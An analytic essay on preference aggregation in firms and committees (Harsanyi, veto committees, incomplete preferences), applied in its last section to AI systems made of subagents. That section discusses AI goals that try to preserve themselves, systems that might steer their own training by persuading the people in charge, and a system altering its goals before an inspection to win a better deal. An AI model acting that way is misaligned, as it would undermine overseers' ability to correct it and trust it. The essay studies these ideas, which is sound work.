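A company with two members, workers and shareholders, shows why. Carrying on as before is worth 0 to everyone, including the company. Plan X is worth 10 to the workers and 0 to the shareholders, and plan Y is worth 0 to the workers and 10 to the shareholders. The company scores X at 6 and Y at 4. How must the company score plan Z, which is worth 5 to each side?

The workers and the shareholders are both indifferent between Z and a coin flip between X and Y, because the flip is also worth 5 to each group on average. The company must therefore be indifferent too. Since it maximizes expected utility, it values the flip at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, so Z must also score 5, which equals 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5. Similarly, a plan worth 2 to the workers and 3 to the shareholders matches a lottery with a 20% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 50% chance of no change. It must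 score 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.4, which equals 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.

Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, notes that the weights are almost arbitrary unless we first fix the members' utility functions. If we multiplied all the workers' utilities by ten and divided their weight by ten, the company would make the same choices, so the weights alone don't measure power.

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Amartya Sen later criticized the theorem as hardly relevant to social ethics. That dispute matters less for a theory of the firm, which uses the weighted sum only to describe what a firm does.

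The bigger limitation is that Harsanyi assumed the group maximizes expected utility. If bargaining produces a maximizer that respects unanimity, it maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but the theorem gives us no reason to think that bargaining will produce one.

### Members who disagree about the facts

Directors agree on the odds of a coin flip, but they often disagree about whether a new dishwasher will sell. Suppose the sales director puts the chance of high demand at 80% and the finance director puts it at 20%. Each could use their own department's budget to make a bet that gains €100,000 if demand is high and loses €200,000 if it is low.

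The sales director expects to gain 0.8 × €100,000 − 0.2 × €200,000 = €40,000, so he wants to bet. The finance director expects to lose €140,000, so she doesn't. Neither cares what happens to the other's budget. A company that goes along with a member whenever nobody else minds should therefore approve his bet and refuse hers. But if the company maximizes expected utility, it has to use the same probability of high demand for both bets, and that probability would have to be above two-thirds to approve his and below two-thirds to refuse hers. The company can avoid this contradiction only by giving one of the directors no weight.

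Philippe Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, showed in the 1990s that the problem is general. When members differ in both beliefs and values, a group that maximizes expected utility usually can't respect all their shared preferences unless it follows only one member.

Some shared preferences may not deserve respect, though. The sales director might support a launch because he expects it to succeed, while the finance director supports it because she expects it to fail and end his expansion plans. At least one of them is probably wrong. The company could settle on a 50% probability of success and maximize a weighted sum of the directors' utilities, as long as it is willing to turn down a few plans that all of them want.

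### Weights that change with power

Even members who agree on the facts may renegotiate their weights. Suppose the appliance company is planning a new factory. Design A is worth 10 to the workers and 4 to the shareholders, design B is worth 4 to the workers and 10 to the shareholders, and every redesign reduces the value to each side by 1.

The company starts with design B. The workers then gain influence, and their weight rises to 0.6. A now scores 7.6 and B scores 6.4, a large enough difference to justify the loss from switching, so the company switches to A. Before construction begins, the shareholders recover and their weight rises to 0.6, so the company switches back to B. It ends up with the design it started with, and each side has lost 2 from the two switches.

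The company maximized a weighted sum at each step, but no fixed set of weights would have produced both changes. If the members had foreseen the changes, both sides would have gained by fixing the weights in advance or by agreeing to require both sides' consent for any redesign. Budgets and precedents partly serve this purpose.

### Why a coin flip can beat both outcomes

Some ways of bargaining conflict with expected utility even when nobody's beliefs or power change. One is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the members' gains. Suppose Vera and Karl both want the company's only parking space. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other, and neither gets it if they fail to agree.

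| How the group scores an option | Vera gets it | Karl gets it | They flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of expected utilities (Nash) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| The lower expected utility | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A group that follows Nash's rule strictly prefers the coin flip to either result of the flip. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because it values a lottery at the average utility of the outcomes, which can't exceed the utility of the best one. The preference violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility. Independence requires that if you are indifferent between two outcomes, replacing one with the other in a lottery makes the lottery neither better nor worse.

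Many people share the preference anyway. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967, in which flipping a coin seems fairer than handing the prize to one person.

But suppose the coin lands in Vera's favour. The product of their gains is back to 0, so if the group applies Nash's rule again, it will want another flip, and it will keep flipping for as long as it can. If flipping costs anything, both will lose. They can avoid this only by committing to the first result.

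The conflict with expected utility is smaller if the members bargain once, over a plan for everything that might happen, and then keep to it. If they can use lotteries, the plan that Nash's rule selects also maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 1 / (uᵢ − dᵢ), where uᵢ is what member i gets from the plan and dᵢ is what she would get without an agreement. Vera and Karl each gain 0.5, so their weights are equal, and the coin flip has the same weighted sum as the other options. The weights depend on the available plans and on what happens without an agreement, though, so a group that reopens the bargain will usually get new weights.

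### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019), who studies the theory of agents for AI safety, looked at groups that have no weights. He imagined a committee that orders a pizza and changes the order only if everyone agrees. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. If they have plain cheese, they will accept either topping, but once they have one topping, they will refuse to swap it for the other. The committee's preferences are therefore incomplete.

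Nobody can exploit this committee. To do so, a trader would have to lead it through a series of swaps that left it with its original pizza and less money, but the members approve a swap only if it leaves none of them worse off. Wentworth also pointed out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, provided the preferences never go round in a circle. The pizza committee needs two members, and more complicated preferences may need more.

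The three departments that kept last year's budget unless they all agreed to change it were also a veto committee. Wentworth's large-scale example of such a committee is a market. Traders make a deal only when nobody expects to lose by it, but what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders have become rich, which depends on their earlier deals. Two markets with identical prices can therefore respond differently to the same offer. The same may be true of two firms with identical plants and products, if past bargains strengthened the sales department in one and the production department in the other.

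A group can also agree on a range of weights rather than exact ones. For example, the workers and shareholders at the appliance company might agree that the workers' weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6. In what Danan calls a unanimity representation, the group prefers one option to another only if the first ranks higher under every set of weights in the range.

| Plan for the old factory | Value to workers | Value to shareholders | Score if workers' weight is 0.4 | Score if workers' weight is 0.6 |
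|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Convert | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Close | 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Flip a coin between keeping and closing | 5.5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

Converting the factory beats keeping or closing it at both ends of the range, and so at every weight in between. Keeping and closing remain unranked because each beats the other at one end. If each side had a full veto, allowing any weight from 0 to 1, all three plans would be unranked. If the two sides agreed on a single weight, they would rank the plans by Harsanyi's weighted sum.

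Danan also allows the members themselves to have incomplete preferences, which seems realistic for a firm, since a union or a bank is a group too. He proves that such a group can't in general respect unanimity while also satisfying the axioms of expected utility and ranking any two options only by how its members value those two. To keep the other conditions, it must give up either completeness or Independence.

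A group that uses a range of weights gives up completeness. It could keep completeness by ranking each plan by its lowest score in the range. Keeping the factory would then score 5.2 and closing it 4.6. But the coin flip would score 5.7, more than either, so the group would have the same problem as Vera and Karl.

### John and David order a pizza

Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind. In Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that although nobody can exploit a veto committee, its members miss out on gains, and that they can get those gains by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences. Their example uses these utilities:

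| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share one pizza and sometimes get a chance to swap it for another. Either can veto a swap. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would be happy to move from mushroom to pepperoni.

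We can't describe these preferences by giving each pizza a score and treating unranked pizzas as equally good. Anchovy would need the same score as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni has to score higher than mushroom.

I will illustrate the contract with figures of my own. Suppose that on 50 evenings John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they eat mushroom 50 times and anchovy 50 times, which gives David a total of 200 and John 150. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy 50 times and pepperoni 50 times, which gives David 250 and John 200. The contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the number of anchovy evenings unchanged.

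If the first kind of evening happens only 20 times and the second 80 times, David would lose by this agreement, because he would give way much more often than John. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of one in four. On average they still eat anchovy 80 times, but they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20 times, and each of them is 20 better off.

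Wentworth and Lorell argue that the trick works whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third option against either. Its members can then gain from a contract of this kind. If no such set of three options remains, a utility function can describe the group's choices. They conclude that a group that never passes up a gain will end up with a utility function.

A group can have a utility function over pizzas without being an expected-utility maximizer. Its preferences must also satisfy Independence, and those of the group that likes coin flips violate it. When a reader raised this in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into it much.

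### What the contract needs

The argument depends on several conditions, some of which Wentworth and Lorell list themselves:

- **John and David need similar beliefs about which swaps will come up.** Each gains 2 when the other gives way and loses 1 when he gives way himself. Suppose each expects to be the one giving way four times as often. David will then insist that John's probability of giving way be at least twice his own, and John will insist on the reverse. No contract of this kind satisfies both. They might be able to bet on their disagreement instead.
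- **Someone has to enforce the contract.** Once John has let the mushroom pizza go, David has an anchovy pizza, which he prefers to the pepperoni he promised to accept.
- **Bargaining must not break down.** Many different contracts would make both of them better off, and some are better for John and others for David. If they can't settle on one, they keep their vetoes and eat mushroom.
- **The swaps must have some chance of happening.** One reader imagined two people dying on a desert island and a boat that can rescue only one of them. Neither will give up his place in return for a later favour, because he won't be alive to receive it.

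### Replies in defence of incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Researchers are still testing the idea, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which simple agents learn to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The proposal would face a serious problem if capable agents always had a reason to complete their preferences.

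Commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only an agent that judges one swap at a time. He suggested a rule he called Caprice. The agent rejects a series of choices if another available series is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It can pick any of the rest. Suppose an agent has John's and David's utility functions, holds a mushroom pizza, and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. It will end up with anchovy or pepperoni, without needing to prefer one to the other.

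Wentworth answered that agents usually don't know which swaps they will be offered later. Thornley replied that they can use probabilities. Suppose the agent can trade its mushroom pizza for anchovy, with a 50% chance of later being able to swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worth 1 by David's utilities and 2 by John's, while trading is worth 2.5 and 2, so the agent will trade. If the chance is only 40%, trading is worth 1.8 by John's utilities, which is less than keeping the mushroom pizza. The agent can then trade or keep the pizza, and neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

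An agent that has passed up an option must later avoid anything worse than that option, so its past choices limit its future ones. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) examined whether such an agent could eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. He built on Bradley's (2015) argument, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, that rational people need not have complete preferences. Petersen's agent excludes any otherwise acceptable plan that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. He proved that, even under uncertainty, this agent avoids plans that are worse by its own standards than another available plan.

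He also found limits on how far the agent's choices can fill in its missing preferences. The choices fill in none unless the agent meets options it hadn't thought of, and even then there will always be some options between which it can choose freely. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

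These replies seem convincing for a single agent that can stick to its own plan, but they help a committee much less. If John agrees to swap mushroom for anchovy because the plan is to swap anchovy for pepperoni next, he has to rely on David not to veto the second swap. The two of them would need an enforceable agreement to follow Thornley's rule.

A committee also has a clearer reason to sign the contract than a single agent does. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson discuss two principles that conflict here. Suppose a coin flip decides which kind of evening it will be. On heads, the contract means anchovy instead of mushroom, and on tails, it means pepperoni instead of anchovy. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the contract, because it replaces a 50% chance of mushroom with a 50% chance of pepperoni. Statewise Maximality allows the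 agent to decline, because however the coin lands, the agent doesn't prefer the pizza it would get with the contract to the one it would get without it. John and David don't face this puzzle, because each has a complete set of utilities and gains on average from the contract.

### Why firms leave their agreements incomplete

Volkswagen's managers, workers and owners have not agreed in advance on how to handle every future plant, even though firms are where John and David's contract should be most likely to work. A firm's members have lawyers and courts, deal with one another for years, and lose a lot of money when they can't agree.

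Wentworth and Lorell challenge the view that groups leave such gains untouched. If the gains are real, someone could arrange the contract and keep a share. This is a fair point, and some consultants and takeover specialists earn their living in roughly this way. But a gain can remain untouched if collecting it would cost more than it is worth.

One drawback of bargaining is that members hide what they would accept. Suppose closing a plant would save a company either €25 million or €60 million, and its workers would agree to the closure for either €20 million or €55 million. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own figure. A company that would save €60 million has a reason to claim it would save only €25 million, and workers who would settle for €20 million have a reason to demand €55 million. If both do so, they miss a deal worth €40 million.

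Better rules of negotiation can't fully solve this. A company that would save €60 million must get at least as much by saying so as it would by claiming €25 million. In this example, making honesty worthwhile for both sides would take €17.5 million on average, but the possible deals are worth only €12.5 million on average. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which another reader mentioned in reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, is a more general version of this result for a buyer and a seller.

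Randomizing is also harder for a firm. John and David will eat many pizzas together, so their luck will even out, but a factory closes only once. Its workers would be unlikely to accept the result of a lottery, even a fair one, and would try to reopen the agreement, as Vera and Karl's group would after the first coin flip. Firms more often trade one issue for another, as the production and sales departments did when they voted for each other's projects. That works only if each side has something the other wants at about the same time.

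Courts can't do much to enforce vague promises, such as the promise to look for alternatives for Volkswagen's plants, and the coalition's members often have their largest disagreements about such promises.

A firm can have complete preferences even if the contract among its members is incomplete, because the members can let a manager decide whatever the contract leaves open. Employees do this when they accept a range of orders in return for a wage. If the manager ranks the options consistently, so does the firm, even though nobody has written the ranking down. But members probably won't give her this authority over the decisions that matter most to them. So we should expect a firm to behave most like a single maximizer when its members leave a decision to a manager or can compensate one another in money, and least like one when a member has a veto and doesn't trust any promise the others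 could make in return for giving it up.

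## What the theory suggests about AI systems made of subagents

Suppose the appliance company uses a chatbot to answer customers, and a man asks how to run his dishwasher with the door open. The developers trained the chatbot to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. They never wrote down how to weigh one aim against the other, so the reply depends on the balance that training produced. Some AI safety researchers describe such tendencies as subagents, which are parts of a larger agent that have their own goals.

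The company might also run several copies of one language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. One copy buys motors, another watches the budget, and the supplier runs a third to sell the motors. These parties are much easier to identify than tendencies inside a single network, because each has its own instructions and we can read the messages they exchange.

Sometimes a programmer writes the compromise into the code. Delivery software might add a route's time in minutes to three times its fuel in litres, and pick the route with the lowest total. The logistics and finance departments may have argued over the number three, but the software only uses it, so the coalition theory applies to those departments rather than to the software. If the company used the same formula to train a network, the network might learn something slightly different, and we would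 again have to guess how it balances its aims.

### Goals that protect themselves

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that advanced AI systems may turn out to resemble coalitions. His essay *Coalitional agency* rests on three assumptions:

- The goals inside an agent behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves.
- The agent also has a goal of making its other goals simpler and more consistent, and this goal has to bargain with the rest.
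- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Ngo responds to the worry that an AI system that keeps simplifying its goals will end up maximizing one thing of no value to people. In a coalition, a goal that gained influence early might keep it even after much cleverer subagents appear. He compares this to his own childhood goals, which still affect what he does. He also suggests that companies and countries can be coalitional agents.

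Ngo also raises objections to each assumption. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems understand their own situation, and saying that their parts do is even more speculative. Training can change a network's goals without the consent of its parts, though Ngo expects future systems to have some influence over their training, for example by creating the training data or persuading the people in charge.

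The hardest thing to explain is why later subagents would keep promises that earlier ones made. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has to expect its future self to do the same. This incentive seems weaker than the one that kept production and sales to their vote trade, because a past self cannot withdraw its support later.

### Agreeing on a procedure

In 2025 Ngo argued that subagents would often have good reason not to merge into one expected-utility maximizer. If they did merge, then by Harsanyi's theorem the merged agent would normally have to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value the tenth cake as much as the first. One of them gets every cake unless the weights are equal, in which case the merged agent doesn't care who gets them and a tiny incentive could sway it. The merged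 agent also can't value fairness between them, and each has a reason to lie about their utilities before merging.

Ngo thinks they would do better to agree on a procedure that each has a reason to follow honestly. Alice could cut a cake and let Bob choose his piece. For other problems, they could vote or each take charge of certain kinds of decision. A procedure can also handle unforeseen problems. Firms already rely on such procedures. The appliance company, for example, lets its sales director choose the models and leaves the factories to the production managers.

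One reader replied that Alice and Bob should welcome a lopsided result if they don't know in advance whom it will favour. Suppose their budget buys ten cakes for whoever turns out to live nearer the bakery, or eight for the other. Each can expect 4.5 cakes on average if they split the budget, and 5 if the nearer one gets all of it. Ngo answered that such deals quickly fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

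Another reader argued that any merger that wastes nothing has to maximize some weighted sum. Ngo answered that this could require putting one party in charge of everything, and the other couldn't trust that party to keep considering her interests. He pointed out that democracies accept some inefficiency for the same reason.

His answer works well for separate parties, such as the motor supplier and the appliance company, but is less convincing for goals inside a single network. A third reader observed that the parts of an animal live or die together, while the members of a community can prosper separately, and that developers usually train a network as one unit. The interests of a chatbot's parts may therefore conflict much less than those of a firm's members.

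Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents made of other agents. He stresses that the larger agent need not be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but probably less than the students in it. He thinks a mathematical theory of such agents would help people specify how an AI system's values should develop. A critic replied that even the human mind is a poor example of a composite agent, and expected early general AI systems to have components that don't act much like agents. Calling a component a subagent is useful only if its supposed goals help us predict what the system does, so experiments could settle the question for a particular system.

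### Subagents as probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a more precise model. They represent each subagent by the probability with which it would produce each outcome on its own. If Pᵢ(o) is subagent i's probability for outcome o, the combined agent's probability is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

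where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called logarithmic pooling, because it takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the probabilities. The final layer of most language models combines scores in a similar way.

Suppose the chatbot has a helpful part and a cautious part with equal weights, and three possible replies to the man with the dishwasher.

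| Reply | Helpful part | Cautious part | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to do it | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Suggest a safer way to find the fault | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the model, a reply's value to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability that subagent gives it. The helpful subagent gets −0.54 on average when it acts alone and −0.51 under the logarithmic pool, so it gains by joining, and the cautious subagent gains just as much. Under the simple average, each would get −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging, which is equivalent to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide, can never benefit one subagent without harming another.

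Logarithmic pooling has the same problem with only two outcomes. If one subagent would explain 90% of the time and another 70%, any pool of the two lies in between, which is worse for the 90% subagent. With three or more outcomes, all the subagents can gain if they share a favourite, as in the table, but some sets of subagents can't all gain under any weights. A subagent's own parts may also lose when it gains, much as a union can benefit from a deal that closes a factory where some of its members work.

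The gains are somewhat odd, though. The helpful part would do best if the chatbot always suggested the safer way, so that part could have gained without a partner by being more decisive. Lee and colleagues also prove that they can split any agent in their model into as many different subagents as they like, so being able to describe a network as a coalition is no evidence that anything inside it bargains. They acknowledge that their components need not correspond to anything researchers could identify in a trained model.

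One explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a chatbot to be friendly seems to make a hostile counterpart easier to bring out, models the chatbot as a weighted mix of components. If a friendly component gains weight while the chatbot's overall behaviour hardly changes, either a hostile component must gain weight too or other friendly components must lose some. This depends on the assumption that overall behaviour hardly changes, which may not hold in real training.

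### What language models prefer when asked

If an AI system's parts had never settled their differences, we might expect its choices to be inconsistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such inconsistency in 23 language models. They made each model choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

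Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.7, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Utility functions fitted the larger models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the earlier votes on whether to keep, convert or close a plant. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strong preferences were reversed. This is what we would expect from Ngo's self-protecting goals, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

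Their method could also hide incomplete preferences, because the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. A committee whose members have vetoes would also look decisive if it were forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one of the same comparisons, between saving lives in different countries. The model ranked the countries when it had to choose, but selected "No preference" for every pair when that option was available. To find out whether it was indifferent or had no ranking, a researcher could add one life to one side, a small improvement like the €20 off Anna's rent.

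Other kinds of question have exposed inconsistencies in models' answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. Someone who would pay at most $300 for one room and $250 for another should be indifferent when the first costs $50 more. No model's answers fitted a single set of dollar values. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

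These were judgements about someone else's tastes, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare them with. The errors could easily come from trouble with numerical questions rather than from rival goals. Consistent answers wouldn't rule out a coalition either, since members who have settled on fixed weights can act like one maximizer.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, and utilities fitted to those choices predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was chosen as the best. Other models judged the work without seeing this promise.

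Across 8,400 pairs, judges who expressed a preference chose the work done for the more preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since the work they did when directly asked to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work for generally harmful causes than when no sponsor was mentioned, so they didn't simply ignore the promises.

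This matters for the comparison with firms because a firm's members contribute in return for inducements, but here a better inducement did not lead to a better contribution. The models may have treated the sponsor as fictional. Still, a model's consistent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence that it would bargain for those it ranks highly.

### Three representatives and one ballot

Researchers can assign goals to a model to avoid having to find out what its goals are. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one language model play three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One representative chose a single plan to put to a vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

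In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule. All 15 left a group worse off than the fallback. When all three representatives had to agree, only two of 24 plans passed, and both benefited everyone.

Ali then ran 60 games with a Qwen model under the unanimity rule. The representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first request another. In one game, the payoffs were:

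| Plan | Proposer | Representative making the request | Third representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another available plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The representative who would have received 33 voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The requested plan would have been better for all three. The proposer could also have offered the other available plan, which would have given it 57 points instead of 41.

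Six of the 60 games ended in a plan that benefited everyone. In a second version of the same games, where the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 did. Across both versions, all 37 plans that helped everyone passed, and all 83 that would have hurt someone failed. Choosing at random among the four plans would have produced one that was good for everyone half the time, so the proposer did much worse than chance without the counts.

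The proposer could see everyone's payoffs but apparently failed to take the others' votes into account. Groups can also miss good deals when members hide what they would accept, but that doesn't explain the result here. A veto therefore protected each group from losses but didn't help the three find a better plan. The study is small and used the same model for every role. A group of different models might do better or worse.

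Other bargaining experiments had more favourable results. In a one-shot game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two of OpenAI's open models behaved much like cooperative agents, and the larger one coordinated better. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o did about as well as human players but used very different strategies. Findings about how people bargain in firms therefore may not carry over to language models, even when the two get similar results.

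### What the firm theory would predict

The theory of the firm suggests at least three predictions about AI systems, none of which these experiments tested. Ali's games ended after a single vote on one plan, and the preference studies didn't follow a model as its goals gained or lost influence.

Cyert and March would expect old commitments to outlast the bargaining power of the members who won them. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for short answers, then switches to rewarding thorough ones on most tasks. The chatbot might keep giving short answers. But slow learning would have the same effect, so a researcher would need evidence that a subagent was preserving the old goal, for example by steering the chatbot toward tasks where short answers still earn rewards.

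A developer can also retrain the network until the habit disappears, or return to a copy saved before it began, whereas a chief executive cannot restore a company to its state before last year's budget. Commitments may therefore not last as long in AI systems as in firms, unless the systems gain control over their own training.

Agreements between programs could also last longer than agreements between people, if each side can check what the other will do. One of Ngo's readers described two AI systems that together watch a successor being built with agreed code. The system being replaced then hands over its resources and shuts down. Ngo replied that this works only if the code states the system's goals explicitly. The delivery software could pass such an inspection, but nobody can currently read a complete set of goals from a neural network. A system might also change its own goals before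 the inspection to get a better deal.

A second prediction is that priorities will jump when the dominant coalition changes. If the chatbot's stronger part always decided the reply, the chance of explaining how to run the dishwasher with its door open would jump from 1% to 19% as the helpful part's weight rose from 0.49 to 0.51. Under logarithmic pooling, it would rise only from about 4.8% to 5.1%. Researchers could gradually strengthen one tendency and see whether the replies change suddenly or smoothly.

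A jump would be harder to interpret in a system made of several copies of one model, because the copies share learned parameters and an update can change all of them at once without any shift in alliances. Copies with different roles may also make the same mistakes, so a majority of them is less informative than a majority of independent directors. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used several different models, but it gave its six agents different abilities rather than conflicting goals, so it doesn't test this prediction either.

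Finally, resource dependence theory predicts that whoever controls scarce resources will gain influence. In a group of AI agents, that could be the agent with access to the factory's database or the largest allowance of computing time. Ali's proposer controlled the ballot, which was useful mainly when the others had no veto. But Ali didn't vary the resources each representative controlled, so the games provide little evidence about whether an agent can turn resources into lasting influence.

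Subagents may also be unable to leave. OpenAI's employees had a strong position partly because Microsoft had offered them jobs, whereas the cautious part of a chatbot can't move to another network. If one copy of a model refuses to work, its operator can usually start another easily, so the group hardly depends on it. The motor supplier can withdraw its agent and sell its motors to someone else, but then the bargaining power belongs to the supplier, and we could explain most of it without knowing anything about the AI.
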